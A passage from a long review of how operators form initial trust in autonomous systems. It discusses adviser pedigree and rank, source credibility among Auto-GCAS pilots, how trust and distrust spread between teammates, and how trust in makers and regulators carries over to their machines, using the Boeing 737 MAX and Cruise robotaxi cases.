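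A low pedigree can also reduce trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan recalls a 2007 finding from her work with Wiegmann that operators were probably more sensitive to "novice" aids' easy errors than to those of "expert" aids. Easy errors are those in which the aid misses something the operator spots at once. She attributes the finding to operators' low expectations of new technology. It is compatible with the earlier result that errors can damage trust in an expert machine more than in an expert human, because it compares novice machines with expert ones.

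Both labels are therefore risky for the coordinator. The drone's first miss may look like proof that the description was wrong if they were told it is an expert, or may confirm their low expectations if they were told it is a novice.

Pedigree matters in a different way when a human and a machine disagree. Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn's *In Automation We Trust?* describes a 2002 mid-air collision between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The automated systems on board directed one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The pilot told to descend did so, but the pilot told to climb followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead.

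The researchers studied this kind of conflict by asking 126 students to pick the safest route for a military convoy. An automated map recommended one route, based on past bomb sites and nearby enemy territory, and a human intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. Students who thought the situation was riskier trusted the officer more, but perceived risk had no detectable relationship with trust in the map. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

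An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes (2012) found the reverse for risk, with people relying more on automation when more was at stake. They had only 40 participants, but they varied the risk themselves, whereas Pearson and colleagues asked students afterwards how risky the situation had felt. Pearson and colleagues' result may therefore come from differences between students, and it doesn't show that raising the stakes would make people rely more on the human.

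Neither experiment varied pedigree. *Who's the real expert here?* (Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn, 2019) varied it in a similar convoy task by describing the human and automated advisers as having different levels of expertise. Participants generally trusted the human more, even when the machine seemed close to an expert, and favoured the machine only when its pedigree was far greater than the human's. Their trust also predicted whose advice they followed. In a version with 200 participants, the advisers disagreed in only two of the eight decisions each person made, so there is less evidence on open conflict than the number of decisions suggests.

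In the convoy experiment, people preferred the human when choosing a route, but in the luggage experiment they depended more on a novice machine than on a novice human when looking for knives. The task may explain the difference, since people may think that a machine is well suited to finding shapes in an image but doubt that it can judge what insurgents will do. The presentation of the advice may also explain it, because the officer in the 2016 experiment had a face and a voice and explained his reasoning, while the map only displayed its information. A coordinator faces the same imbalance when the drone's "clear" comes from a screen and an experienced handler expresses doubts in person. These results do not support a general rule about how much extra expertise a machine needs before people prefer it.

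### Rank

An organisation can also give an agent a rank. In the armed forces, rank usually suggests competence, so a recommendation from a superior should carry more weight than one from a subordinate. Gall and Stanton (2024), in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, expected higher rank to give human-like agents' recommendations more weight too.

In one study, 31 people guided aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game. An artificial teammate recommended routes, which the participants could accept, reject or ignore. Every participant had a rank of two stars. The teammate's avatar looked either human or machine-like and showed a rank of one, two or three stars, but all versions of the teammate had the same error rates. Each participant played 24 rounds, eight with a teammate of each rank.

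Participants were more likely to accept recommendations from one-star subordinates than from three-star superiors, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The odds of acceptance were 1.56 times as high for subordinates, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 1.88. Participants accepted about a fifth of recommendations overall. If they accepted 20% of a superior's recommendations, an odds ratio of 1.56 would mean that they accepted about 28% of a subordinate's.

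They also blamed human-like superiors more than human-like subordinates for the team's errors, by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale. One participant said they had "expected more from 3-star agents". Gall and Stanton cite another experiment that agrees with theirs, in which people playing a labyrinth game found a robot follower more competent and trustworthy than a robot leader. But leaders and followers do different jobs, so status alone may not explain that difference.

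Several problems make the rank result hard to believe. After each round, participants rated whether their teammate was a leader or a follower, and their answers barely differed between ranks (p = 0.921). The stars were meant to make the three-star agents seem more like leaders, and they clearly didn't. Participants may still have noticed the stars but answered from behaviour, since all the teammates behaved alike.

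The statistical evidence is also weaker than the narrow interval suggests. The 8,195 decisions analysed came from only 31 people, and one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. If the model treated them as independent, as ordinary logistic regression does, it overstated the certainty of the result. The number of recorded decisions also varied from 2,235 for the lowest rank to 3,231 for the highest, even though participants played the same number of rounds with each. The experiment gives a reason to doubt that a high rank automatically makes people trust an agent, but it is poor evidence that a low rank helps.

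### When the experimenter is the only source

In nearly all these experiments, participants learned everything they knew about the agent from the researchers. Nobody told the drivers that the car's introduction was marketing, or the students that the luggage aid had failed at another airport. In the convoy task, two advisers disagreed about the route, but the researchers described both advisers and no one disputed the descriptions. The results therefore show how a message affects people who have little reason to ask who is behind it.

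This probably makes the effects larger than they would be in a rescue team. A coordinator who hears that a drone is an expert can ask who decided that, and may get a different answer from a neighbouring team. *Two Routes to Trust Calibration* goes a little further than most of this work. It varied both the car's brand and the information about its reliability before automated driving. But a brand is only one clue to a message's source, and it doesn't contradict the message.

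The chatbot experiment shows that people don't always believe what a researcher tells them about an AI. According to MIT News, 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) reports that even fewer people in the last group, 24%, said they perceived the chatbot as malicious. Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers, suggested that people may be biased towards positive views or may want to judge the AI for themselves.

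Believing a description of the chatbot as manipulative was associated with much lower trust, but may not have caused it. GPT-3 users who concluded that the chatbot was manipulative gave it an average of 2.38 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.81 among everyone who had read that description. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but not the conclusions, and a frustrating conversation may have led someone to decide that the chatbot was both untrustworthy and manipulative. The 3.81 average is therefore a better guide to the description's effect, and we can't infer from the 2.38 what the effect would have been if everyone had believed it.

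The study also differs from practice in its timing. Jensen and colleagues excluded anyone who waited more than ten minutes after the video before answering, so that the video would be fresh in participants' minds. The coordinator may hear about the drone in January and not fly it until March, and by then they may have forgotten details of the briefing or heard other people describe the drone.

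## Who tells them: engineers, fellow operators and rumour

By March, the coordinator may have heard about the drone from the maker's engineer, from the manager who bought it, and from a coordinator in the next valley who flew one all winter. Even if all three say that it rarely misses anyone on open ground, the coordinator will probably believe one of them more than the others. *Source credibility* is the extent to which an operator believes a source is competent, honest and informed about the agent. This judgement can be wrong. For example, an operator may believe a confident engineer who is mistaken, or ignore a nervous volunteer who is right.

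The National Academies report describes trust as depending partly on reputation and on the talk that builds it, including gossip. It suggests that both may matter more as AI systems take on more autonomous roles. But its model of trust has only two parties, so it leaves out colleagues who pass on stories.

### What makes a source credible

Competence is general skill in the subject. Someone who has flown drones for twenty years is competent but may never have flown this model, so the coordinator has to judge separately how well that person knows this agent. A trainee who flew the new drone last week knows more about it than the veteran does, at least about the situations that came up in those flights.

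Honesty is the willingness to say what one believes, even if the listener or the employer won't like it. A sales representative may know exactly where the drone fails but not say so.

Sources also differ in whether they too will suffer if the agent fails. A person who will be on the hill when the drone makes a mistake has a reason to check the maker's figures and to mention faults, although being at risk doesn't in itself show them how good the drone is. Personal risk can also distort a report, since someone who nearly died because of a rare fault may talk as if it happened every week.

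For a fighter pilot who hears about a new automatic system, the usual sources might compare as follows.

| Source | Competence | Knowledge of this system | Possible reason to shade the truth | Shares the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who built it | High in engineering, but usually doesn't fly | The most detailed | Wants the project to succeed | Not on board |
| Manager in charge of it | Varies | Mostly second-hand | Has a budget to defend | Not on board |
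| Pilot who has flown it | High in flying | First-hand, from a limited number of flights | Few | Yes |
| Pilot who repeats a rumour | High in flying | None | Few | Yes |

The listener may struggle to tell the last two apart, because both are pilots and both may sound sure.

### How Auto-GCAS works

Much of the field evidence on sources of information concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. When a US Air Force F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, Auto-GCAS takes control, flies the aircraft clear, and hands control back to the pilot. It is meant to prevent "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, perhaps because they are disoriented, overloaded with tasks, or unconscious after a hard turn. Auto-GCAS is highly autonomous because it acts without the pilot's approval, but its task is so narrow that it resembles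 an autopilot more than a wingman. It is a useful case for studying initial trust because pilots' lives depend on it and most of them have to judge it without ever seeing it save anyone.

According to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014), the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path over the map, and compares the path with the shape of the ground nearby. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

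The designers did not want the system to take over before the pilot would have acted, and they called a recovery that started too early a nuisance. To find out what pilots considered too early, they had test pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

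Earlier projects had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but this one used time. It found that pilots accept a recovery if it is aggressive and starts no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to clear the ground. Any allowance for errors in the map, the position sensors or the predicted manoeuvre has to fit within those 1.5 seconds, during which an aircraft at 900 km/h covers 375 metres.

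The 1.5-second rule also explains why the system doesn't just warn the pilot. Even an alert pilot needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably, so a useful warning would come too early to satisfy the rule. Older warning systems annoyed pilots so much that some switched them off. The designers gave Auto-GCAS three principles, ranked in an order that a pilot would be unlikely to guess from the system's name alone: do no harm, do not impede, and avoid collision.

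Development of Auto-GCAS began in 1984 and took 30 years. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air-safety investigators, describes fierce resistance from pilots despite the lives the system could save. American funding ran out in 1996, and the team continued with help from Sweden. In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. According to the business case that followed, the rate of ground collisions had not changed despite numerous warning systems, and fighters could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS. The Air Force introduced it in September 2014 (Lachance, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, 2015). Pilots can still switch it off, so their opinion of it affects whether it is used.

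### Whom the test pilots believed

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of 15 test pilots who had flown the system. The study took place before the system reached ordinary squadrons. The pilots were 28 to 65 years old and had worked with the system for a median of 2.5 years. They filled in an online questionnaire and gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences, meals and evenings out, partly to learn how they talk.

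Most of the pilots strongly agreed with positive statements about the engineers and managers, such as that they were competent and that pilots could talk honestly with them. Pilots said that believing the teams were competent had raised their trust in Auto-GCAS before they flew it. They also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or an engineer did.

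The pilots could think highly of the engineers and still prefer to hear from another pilot. A competent engineering team is a reason to expect a well-built system, whoever describes it. But when one of the engineers gives the briefing, the pilots also have to decide whether that person understands what it is like to lose control of the aircraft close to the ground. A team could use both kinds of credibility by having the engineer explain the 1.5-second rule and a test pilot describe the flights that produced it.

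The preference for a fellow pilot is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Koltai and colleagues don't report how many of the 15 expressed it, and those who did were predicting their own reactions, which people often get wrong. A fellow pilot knows how to fly, may have flown this system, shares the risk and belongs to the same close-knit profession, and we can't tell from the interviews which of these made a fellow pilot more persuasive.

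Fellow pilots also disagreed with one another. Auto-GCAS can show two chevrons on the pilot's display, which move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over. Some pilots liked the chevrons because they gave them a chance to pull up first. Others feared that pilots would use them as a gauge for flying closer to the ground. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. The advice a squadron received could therefore depend on which test pilot it asked.

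The Air Force often gave combat systems priority over safety systems, and some of its members believed that collisions with the ground "weed out the weak". Supporters therefore began presenting Auto-GCAS to decision makers and pilots as an improvement for combat as well as safety. The credentials of the people making the case also mattered. If opinion improved as a result, nobody can separate the effect of the new message from the effect of the people who delivered it.

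Even a credible presenter may have trouble persuading pilots that they need the system themselves. Nearly every pilot in the study mentioned a colleague who had died by flying into the ground, but they tended to describe Auto-GCAS as something the fighter community needed rather than something they personally needed. Pilots with this attitude can believe everything they are told about the system's reliability and still see little reason to leave it on.

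### Where their trust began

Koltai and colleagues gave the pilots a graph of trust against the system's capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two matched. The pilots marked where they had started and where they were now. Eleven completed the graph. They tended to start below the line, which indicated undertrust, and to move close to it with experience, but they ended slightly below it.

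These results fit the claim that a good opinion of the engineers raised the pilots' trust before they flew, because trust can rise and still be too low. The pilots attributed their caution to their training, which taught them that healthy scepticism is essential when testing a new system.

The graph is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it appears. It compares trust with the capability the pilots *perceived*, and no one checked their marks against the system's record. A mark below the line means the pilot reports trusting the system less than they think it deserves, which might be a deliberate safety margin. The pilots also marked their starting point from memory, sometimes years later and after learning that the system worked, which could make their early doubts look less justified than they were at the time. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, a 2025 case study, uses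 a better kind of record to examine how trust changed, drawing on over 200 hours of flight-test data collected between 2021 and 2023.

What the test pilots had heard about Auto-GCAS seems to have mattered less than how it behaved once they had flown it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) identifies the avoidance of false alarms as the main influence on their trust. It also lists the system's reliability, the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched the pilots' own training. Most of the questions in the online survey were about the engineers and managers, but the article leaves those questions out, which may be part of the reason people rank low as an influence.

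Some pilots trusted the system too much. Three of the 15 said that having it would change how pilots fly, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower because of it. The designers intended Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that happened when pilots were not counting on it. If a popular pilot tells a squadron that it "always" works, that exaggeration is more dangerous because the pilot is credible.

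### Rumours and mistaken experience

While collecting data, Koltai and colleagues came across gossip that Auto-GCAS didn't work, although none of the aircraft that had crashed carried it. They also met pilots who believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had actually flown with other systems. The researchers blame the confusion on the military's heavy use of acronyms, the similar names of different systems, the long development, and possibly rumours spread by opponents.

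Mistaken first-hand accounts are harder for a listener to detect than gossip. A pilot who says "I've flown it, and it kept going off for no reason" is competent, honest and exposed to the same risk as the listener, and seems to know the system. They will say yes if asked whether they have flown it, so it would be better to ask what happened. If they remember a voice telling them to pull up and then pulling up themselves, they were probably describing a warning system rather than an autonomous one.

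A rescue coordinator could make the same mistake. Suppose a neighbouring team complains that "the drone" misses people in bracken, but its drone has older image-analysis software than the one the coordinator is getting. The complaint would be accurate for the team's drone but might not apply to the coordinator's. The coordinator could discover the difference by asking which model and software version the team uses.

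Koltai and colleagues conclude that such misinformation can create distrust. This seems likely, since hearing that a system failed is a reason to distrust it. But they didn't measure how many pilots had heard the rumours, how many believed them, or how much less those pilots trusted the system.

### How the engineers saw the pilots

In the companion study, Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers who had worked on Auto-GCAS and interviewed 12 of them. Thirteen of the 15 were flight-test engineers, with between one and twenty years on the project. The respect was mutual, as most of the engineers agreed or strongly agreed that the pilots, managers and other engineers they worked with were competent and professional.

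The engineers felt responsible for the test pilots' lives, so they had more at stake than a salesperson would. They said they tried to compensate for not flying the system themselves by being especially meticulous with data. Niedober and colleagues suggest that pilots who understood these motives might accept automated safety systems more readily. They didn't test this, but it would be easy to do by telling only half the pilots in a briefing how the engineers work.

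The engineers filled in the same kind of trust graph, starting from when they first heard of Auto-GCAS. They too began with less trust than they thought the system deserved, and on average they still trusted it slightly too little at the end. They said their final trust depended on test results and that their first impression had little effect on it. People who pride themselves on following evidence would be expected to say this, and the graph can't confirm their explanation.

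Niedober and colleagues also asked both groups for the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto-GCAS, on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale. Among the engineers, 80% chose step 7, where the machine acts and then informs the human, as did about 65% of the pilots. When the engineers guessed what pilots would choose, 46% said step 7, the most common answer. Niedober and colleagues take this as a sign that the engineers understood the pilots. But more than half of the engineers guessed something else, and those who guessed step 7 may have assumed that pilots thought as they did.

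Participants in both studies had helped to develop or test the system, so they were likely to view it favourably, as Koltai and colleagues acknowledge. People with connections to the test community helped to recruit the pilots, and one of the researchers, Mark Skoog of NASA, had worked on terrain data for automatic ground-collision avoidance. Pilots may have been reluctant to criticise engineers they would see again at work, and those who disliked the project may have left it or never joined. The studies suggest how sources influence trust but can't show that they do, because each group had 15 people and neither study compared them with pilots who had heard about the system from someone else.

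### Stories among operational pilots

Operational pilots had not chosen or tested the system. In an online survey of 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots, only about 12% (roughly 17 pilots) said they had experienced an activation. The others could learn from their own flights that the system didn't interfere, but not whether it would save them. Their trust that it would save them still depended on what others had told them, what they knew of its design and their general attitudes. In that respect, it was still initial trust, even among pilots who had flown with the system for months.

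The survey found that trust was associated with several kinds of factor, including what pilots had learned about the system and the situation they were in. Pilots answered questions about these factors and their attitudes to the system in the same questionnaire, so the survey can't show which came first. A pilot who already liked Auto-GCAS may have been more willing to read about it and to believe good reports.

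The Air Force also began a four-year field study. According to Lachance, the researchers planned to visit bases from Utah to South Korea and follow how pilots' trust developed. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) covers the first year. The researchers used loosely structured interviews to ask F-16 pilots how their opinions had formed and changed, with "stories and reputation" as a separate topic alongside the display, the system's transparency and its effect on flying. Some influences raised trust and others lowered it, but the system was generally well received. This differs from the fierce resistance of earlier decades, though by 2017 pilots also had a working system and news of the people it had saved.

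Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes one of these rescues, in which a trainee from an allied air force passed out from g-forces during a training flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that the system detected the coming crash, took over and rolled the aircraft upright. A few months later, the trainee met test pilots and engineers from the squadron that had tested the system. By then, the Air Force credited Auto-GCAS with saving four pilots.

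A pilot whose life the system saved could be one of the most persuasive sources, but the trainee was unconscious at the crucial moment, so the account of what the system did has to come from the aircraft's data and the people who analysed it. The story shows that the system can work, but not how often it does. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of times the system should have acted and didn't, and pilots in those cases may not survive to report them. For example, four rescues would be an excellent record if there had been four emergencies, but not if there had been forty.

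A rescue team would have the same problem. Teams talk about the missing walker the drone found, and the maker may put the story on its website. But if the drone flies over someone without spotting them and no one finds out, no one can talk about it.

### Reports between teammates

Laboratory studies can follow more closely how a report passes from one person to another. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, had 15 pairs of participants look for threats in pictures with the help of two simulated drones, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the two partners were randomly assigned one drone each. They checked ten locations, with three seconds for each, and then saw how many times they and their drone had been right. They rated their own drone, told their partner the rating, and then rated their partner's drone.

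After the first session, each participant rated a drone they knew only from a number their partner reported, which is a pure case of initial trust. In later sessions, many participants had used both drones, so a partner's report added to their own experience.

The researchers fitted two mathematical models to the ratings. The first used only participants' own experience, while the second also included their partner's reports and gave more weight to partners they trusted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first model's average error was 0.075 for the better drone and 0.095 for the worse one. The second model's errors were smaller, at 0.044 and 0.069.

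This is good evidence that participants took their partner's ratings into account, but it probably overstates how much they would do so at work. The first model is a version of the second with the effect of reports set to zero, so the second had more freedom to fit the same data. Participants also had to rate the drone immediately after seeing a number for it, which may have encouraged them to move their rating towards that number. Partners shared a bonus for team performance, so they had no reason to mislead each other.

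*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers in a similar task with 64 people. Friends trusted their partners much more than strangers did. In both kinds of pair, a partner's reports affected trust in the drones, and the researchers found no significant difference in the size of the effect. The study therefore did not show that people give more weight to reports from partners they trust more.

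One explanation is that participants judged a partner's honesty separately from their knowledge of drones. In this task, friends and strangers had the same chance to observe the drones and little reason to lie about them, so friendship may not have mattered. But 32 pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference. Friendship might also matter more where honesty is in doubt, for instance if admitting that the drone failed could embarrass the person who bought it.

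A number also conveys less than people do at work, where they give reasons, sigh at the screen and ignore the agent's advice in front of others. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams about how they reacted when a human or AI teammate spread trust or distrust of an AI teammate. Their accounts suggest that both spread more readily when the teammate spreading them seems trustworthy. However, this evidence relies on people explaining afterwards why they changed their minds. A participant who already shared a teammate's doubts may have found that teammate trustworthy because they agreed.

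A laboratory experiment by Duan and colleagues studied how trust and distrust spread within and between teams. Forty people worked in pairs of linked teams, each with two humans and an AI, to carry out simulated reconnaissance with a remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people came to trust or distrust the AI by working with it directly. Between teams, word of mouth played a larger part, particularly when it was negative. Participants also favoured members of their own team when judging whoever spread the trust or distrust.

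This is close to the coordinator's position before the drone arrives, when their only information may be a complaint from the next valley. The favouritism could also help explain why pilots prefer to hear from pilots. However, each run needed four people, so 40 participants make only about ten runs, and the members of a run influenced one another by design. Positive and negative reports are also hard to make equally strong. "It missed a casualty" is more specific and alarming than "it's been fine", so the difference may come from what people usually have to say.

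Greater caution after a bad report may also be reasonable. If believing a false complaint leads to an unnecessary ground search, while ignoring a true one could lead to a death, the coordinator has good reason to give complaints more weight. Distrust that spreads easily is therefore a problem only if it leads to worse decisions, and the experiment's findings on trust don't show whether it does.

### Same message, different source

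To measure the effect of source credibility, researchers would need to give operators the same statement from different people. None of the studies above does this. The test pilots heard different things from engineers and colleagues, and the friends and strangers passed on whatever rating they had reached. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) instead kept the teammate's role the same and varied what the teammate expressed. It trained an actor to express high, neutral or low trust in an AI while playing a game with 42 participants.

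An experiment could give every coordinator the same sentence about the drone: "It found 17 of the 20 volunteers we hid on the moor." Some would hear it from the maker's engineer, some from a manager and some from a fellow coordinator. The researchers would say that all three had watched the same trial, so that no speaker seemed to know more than the others. They could then count how many of the drone's sectors each coordinator also assigned to walkers in the search plan.

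If the fellow coordinator proved more persuasive, a second version could test why. Half of those who heard from the engineer would also learn that the engineer is a volunteer on the team and will be out on the hill relying on the drone. If this made the engineer as persuasive as the coordinator, the likely reason would be shared stakes or team membership. A further group could hear that the engineer will rely on the drone as a member of a different team, which would help to separate these two explanations.

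The researchers should also make the statement false for some participants, by giving them a drone that finds only 10 of 20. A credible source raises trust in a bad drone as well as a good one, so if the experiment measured only trust, the most persuasive source could look like the best one to send.

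## How trust in an organisation passes to its agent

People can trust or distrust a machine because of the organisation behind it, even if nobody has recommended or described the machine to them. A coordinator who has relied on a firm's avalanche beacons for ten years may trust its new drone on sight. Another, who remembers the firm hiding a fault in those beacons, may distrust the drone just as quickly. In *trust transfer*, trust or distrust passes from one party to another that is linked with it. This requires a link to the particular agent, whereas McKnight's institution-based trust can rest on a general belief that laws and guarantees work.

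An operator may trust the drone because they trust its maker, its deployer, or a regulator or certifier. An operator who thinks well of the maker's engineers has reason to expect a good design. The deployer, here the rescue service, chooses what to buy, pays for maintenance and decides what happens to the footage. A regulator or certifier declares that the drone meets a standard, and its opinion is valuable mainly because it neither built nor bought the drone. Akiyoshi (2025), in *Human AI Collaboration for Trust Management*, points out that standards and citizen advisory boards promoted trust in earlier innovations, and suggests similar arrangements for teams of humans and AI.

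These routes can have opposite effects on trust. A coordinator may admire the drone's maker but suspect that the rescue service bought the drone to cut paid staff. If a neighbouring service bought the same model to search more ground at night, its coordinators might trust the drone more.

### The Social Triad model

Most research on trust in robots considers two parties, the user and the robot. *User, Robot, Deployer* (Cameron and Collins, 2021) added a third, the deployer, and *The Social Triad Model* (Cameron, Collins and colleagues, 2023) developed the idea. In this model, the deployer is whoever the user holds responsible for the robot. It may be a researcher, a manager or a company, and need not have programmed the robot. The deployer decides what the robot is for and what the user may do with it, and may also learn about the user through the robot, for example from a record of how fast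 they work.

Some of the evidence for the model comes from questionnaires. When researchers ask whether a robot is sincere or benevolent, some participants tick "does not apply" and explain that the robot has no will of its own or serves somebody else. In a study by Komatsu, people shifted some of the blame for a robot's error to its owner, but did not shift blame for a person's error to that person's manager. People who rate a robot's benevolence may therefore be partly rating its deployer.

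The model's main prediction is that people who are suspicious of the deployer will trust a robot less, even if the robot, the task and the interaction are identical. A two-party model predicts no such difference. The model also predicts that users' views of the deployer explain some of the variation between them that researchers usually attribute to age or experience with robots. Involving users in planning the work should raise their trust in the deployer and, as a result, in the robot. If users distrust the deployer, a robot's apology for a mistake may reduce their trust in the robot, because the apology looks like manipulation. The 2023 version adds that a robot's apparent independence "may" weaken the deployer's influence, a claim that is hard to refute because almost any result would fit it.

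Cameron and colleagues support the model with three attempts to run the same experiment. Participants had to guide a robot arm by hand over bolts in narrow transparent tubes so that it could pull them out with a magnet. Staff and students at the researchers' university volunteered readily and raised few concerns. Their jobs and studies did not depend on how well they did.

The researchers then took the arm to a manufacturing firm without a union. Workers there feared the firm would use poor results to decide whom to make redundant. The researchers held focus groups and design workshops, promised to give the firm only combined results, and convinced the workers that the research team was in charge of the experiment. The workers' attitudes to collaborative robots improved considerably, and the study went ahead.

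At an aerospace firm, the workers' union was already in dispute with management over automation. The workforce dismissed the researchers' assurances of independence, management did not think workshops were feasible, and the experiment never took place.

These cases make the model plausible, but nobody measured how much participants trusted the deployer. The workshops at the manufacturing firm also taught people about robots and gave them some say in how they would work with the robots, so the change of deployer may not explain why attitudes improved. The aerospace case produced no ratings of the robot. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that the model "still remains to be formally tested".

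The factory workers' doubts may also have been well founded. The arm could pick up every bolt and still put someone out of work. Keeping their jobs was one of the workers' goals, so evidence that the arm was reliable would not have addressed their concern. They needed to know what the firm planned to do with the robot and the data.

A robot can keep a secret only if whoever controls it allows it to. In a workshop where 11 people built Lego models of care robots, one participant said it would be easier to ask a robot to keep a secret than to ask a person. When the researchers told everyone to reverse their stories, the same participant worried that a manager might take advantage of what the robot knew.

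Cameron and colleagues propose a cleaner test, in which researchers tell some people that an emergency robot belongs to the health service and tell others that the same robot belongs to the police, whom people trust less. It would help to ask participants separately whether the robot will work and whether it will act in their interest. If only the second answer differed between the groups, trust in the deployer would mainly affect beliefs about the robot's purpose.

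### What the inference assumes

A good opinion of an organisation is a reason to trust its agent only if certain other things are true. A coordinator who trusts a drone because of its maker or the authority that approved it is relying on five premises.

1. The organisation is competent and honest.
2. It has examined this agent.
3. It did so in conditions like those the operator will meet.
4. The agent has not changed since.
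5. The organisation would report failures even against its own interest.

A coordinator can be fairly sure of each premise and still have a weak argument. If the five premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 59%. In practice they are not independent, since a dishonest firm is also less likely to report failures. A false premise removes a reason to trust the drone but doesn't show that the drone is bad, so the coordinator is left judging it as they would an unknown firm's drone.

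Two well-documented failures show how each premise can be false. The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS acted without the pilots' approval, and it acted on false sensor readings in two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

The other case is a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

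**Competence and honesty.** Boeing had built airliners for decades, so pilots and airlines had good reason to think it competent. But a firm's reputation is based on the work of thousands of people, and a particular system may depend on only a few of them. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about MCAS. Airlines could infer little about those two pilots' honesty from Boeing's record of building aircraft.

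The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, as American law allows. Its approval therefore relied heavily on Boeing's own work, and an airline that trusted the aircraft because both Boeing and the FAA vouched for it had less independent evidence than it seemed to have. A coordinator who sees an approval mark on a drone should ask what the mark covers. The authority may have checked that the radio doesn't interfere with other equipment without testing whether the drone can find anyone.

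**Similar conditions.** Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it quickly. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the simulator tests behind this assumption triggered the movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms that this failure set off for the crews of both aircraft that crashed.

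Cruise's cars had driven millions of miles without a driver, but very few of those miles would have involved a person trapped under the car. Pulling over is a sensible response to many collisions, and the robotaxi's software misread this one as a side impact. Even a long and genuine record can therefore provide very little evidence about how a car will handle a rare event.

An assessment of a system supports trust in it only if the system has not changed since. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During development, it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail much further each time. The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed did not know about the extension and agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on training. Pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS either. The group's judgement may have been reasonable for the version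 it knew about, but Boeing had since changed the software.

This premise can fail every few weeks for agents that receive software updates, because after an update, earlier tests no longer describe exactly what the operator is using. The update may well improve the agent, as Cruise intended when it recalled 950 robotaxis in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision.

In 2017 Boeing discovered that the warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, but the company did not tell the FAA until after the first crash.

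Cruise staff met regulators the day after the accident and tried to show them the full video, but had trouble with their internet connection and didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but found no evidence that staff had set out to mislead regulators. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

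An organisation can't report a failure that its staff are afraid to mention. Flight Safety Foundation says that warnings about risk will travel up and down an organisation only if employees and managers trust each other. An operator can partly check whether warnings get through at a maker by asking for its list of known faults. If the maker of a complex machine has no faults to list, it either hasn't looked for them or isn't disclosing them.

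### How distrust reached the regulators

Distrust spread through the same links as trust. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and European regulators followed the next day, while the FAA waited until 13 March. Other regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft. This time the European regulator carried out its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. These decisions are better evidence of lost trust than a questionnaire, because delay was costly. But they also have other possible explanations, such as regulators' fear of being blamed for a third crash.

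In the Cruise case, one regulator had approved an expansion of the company's paid driverless service in August 2023, less than two months before the accident. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The missing information was evidence about Cruise, but it also deepened the doubts that the dragging had raised about the robotaxis, because regulators depended on the company to tell them about other faults. Waymo, a rival, kept its permits and went on carrying passengers in the same city, so the regulators' distrust did not extend to every robotaxi.

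### Brand trust in self-driving cars

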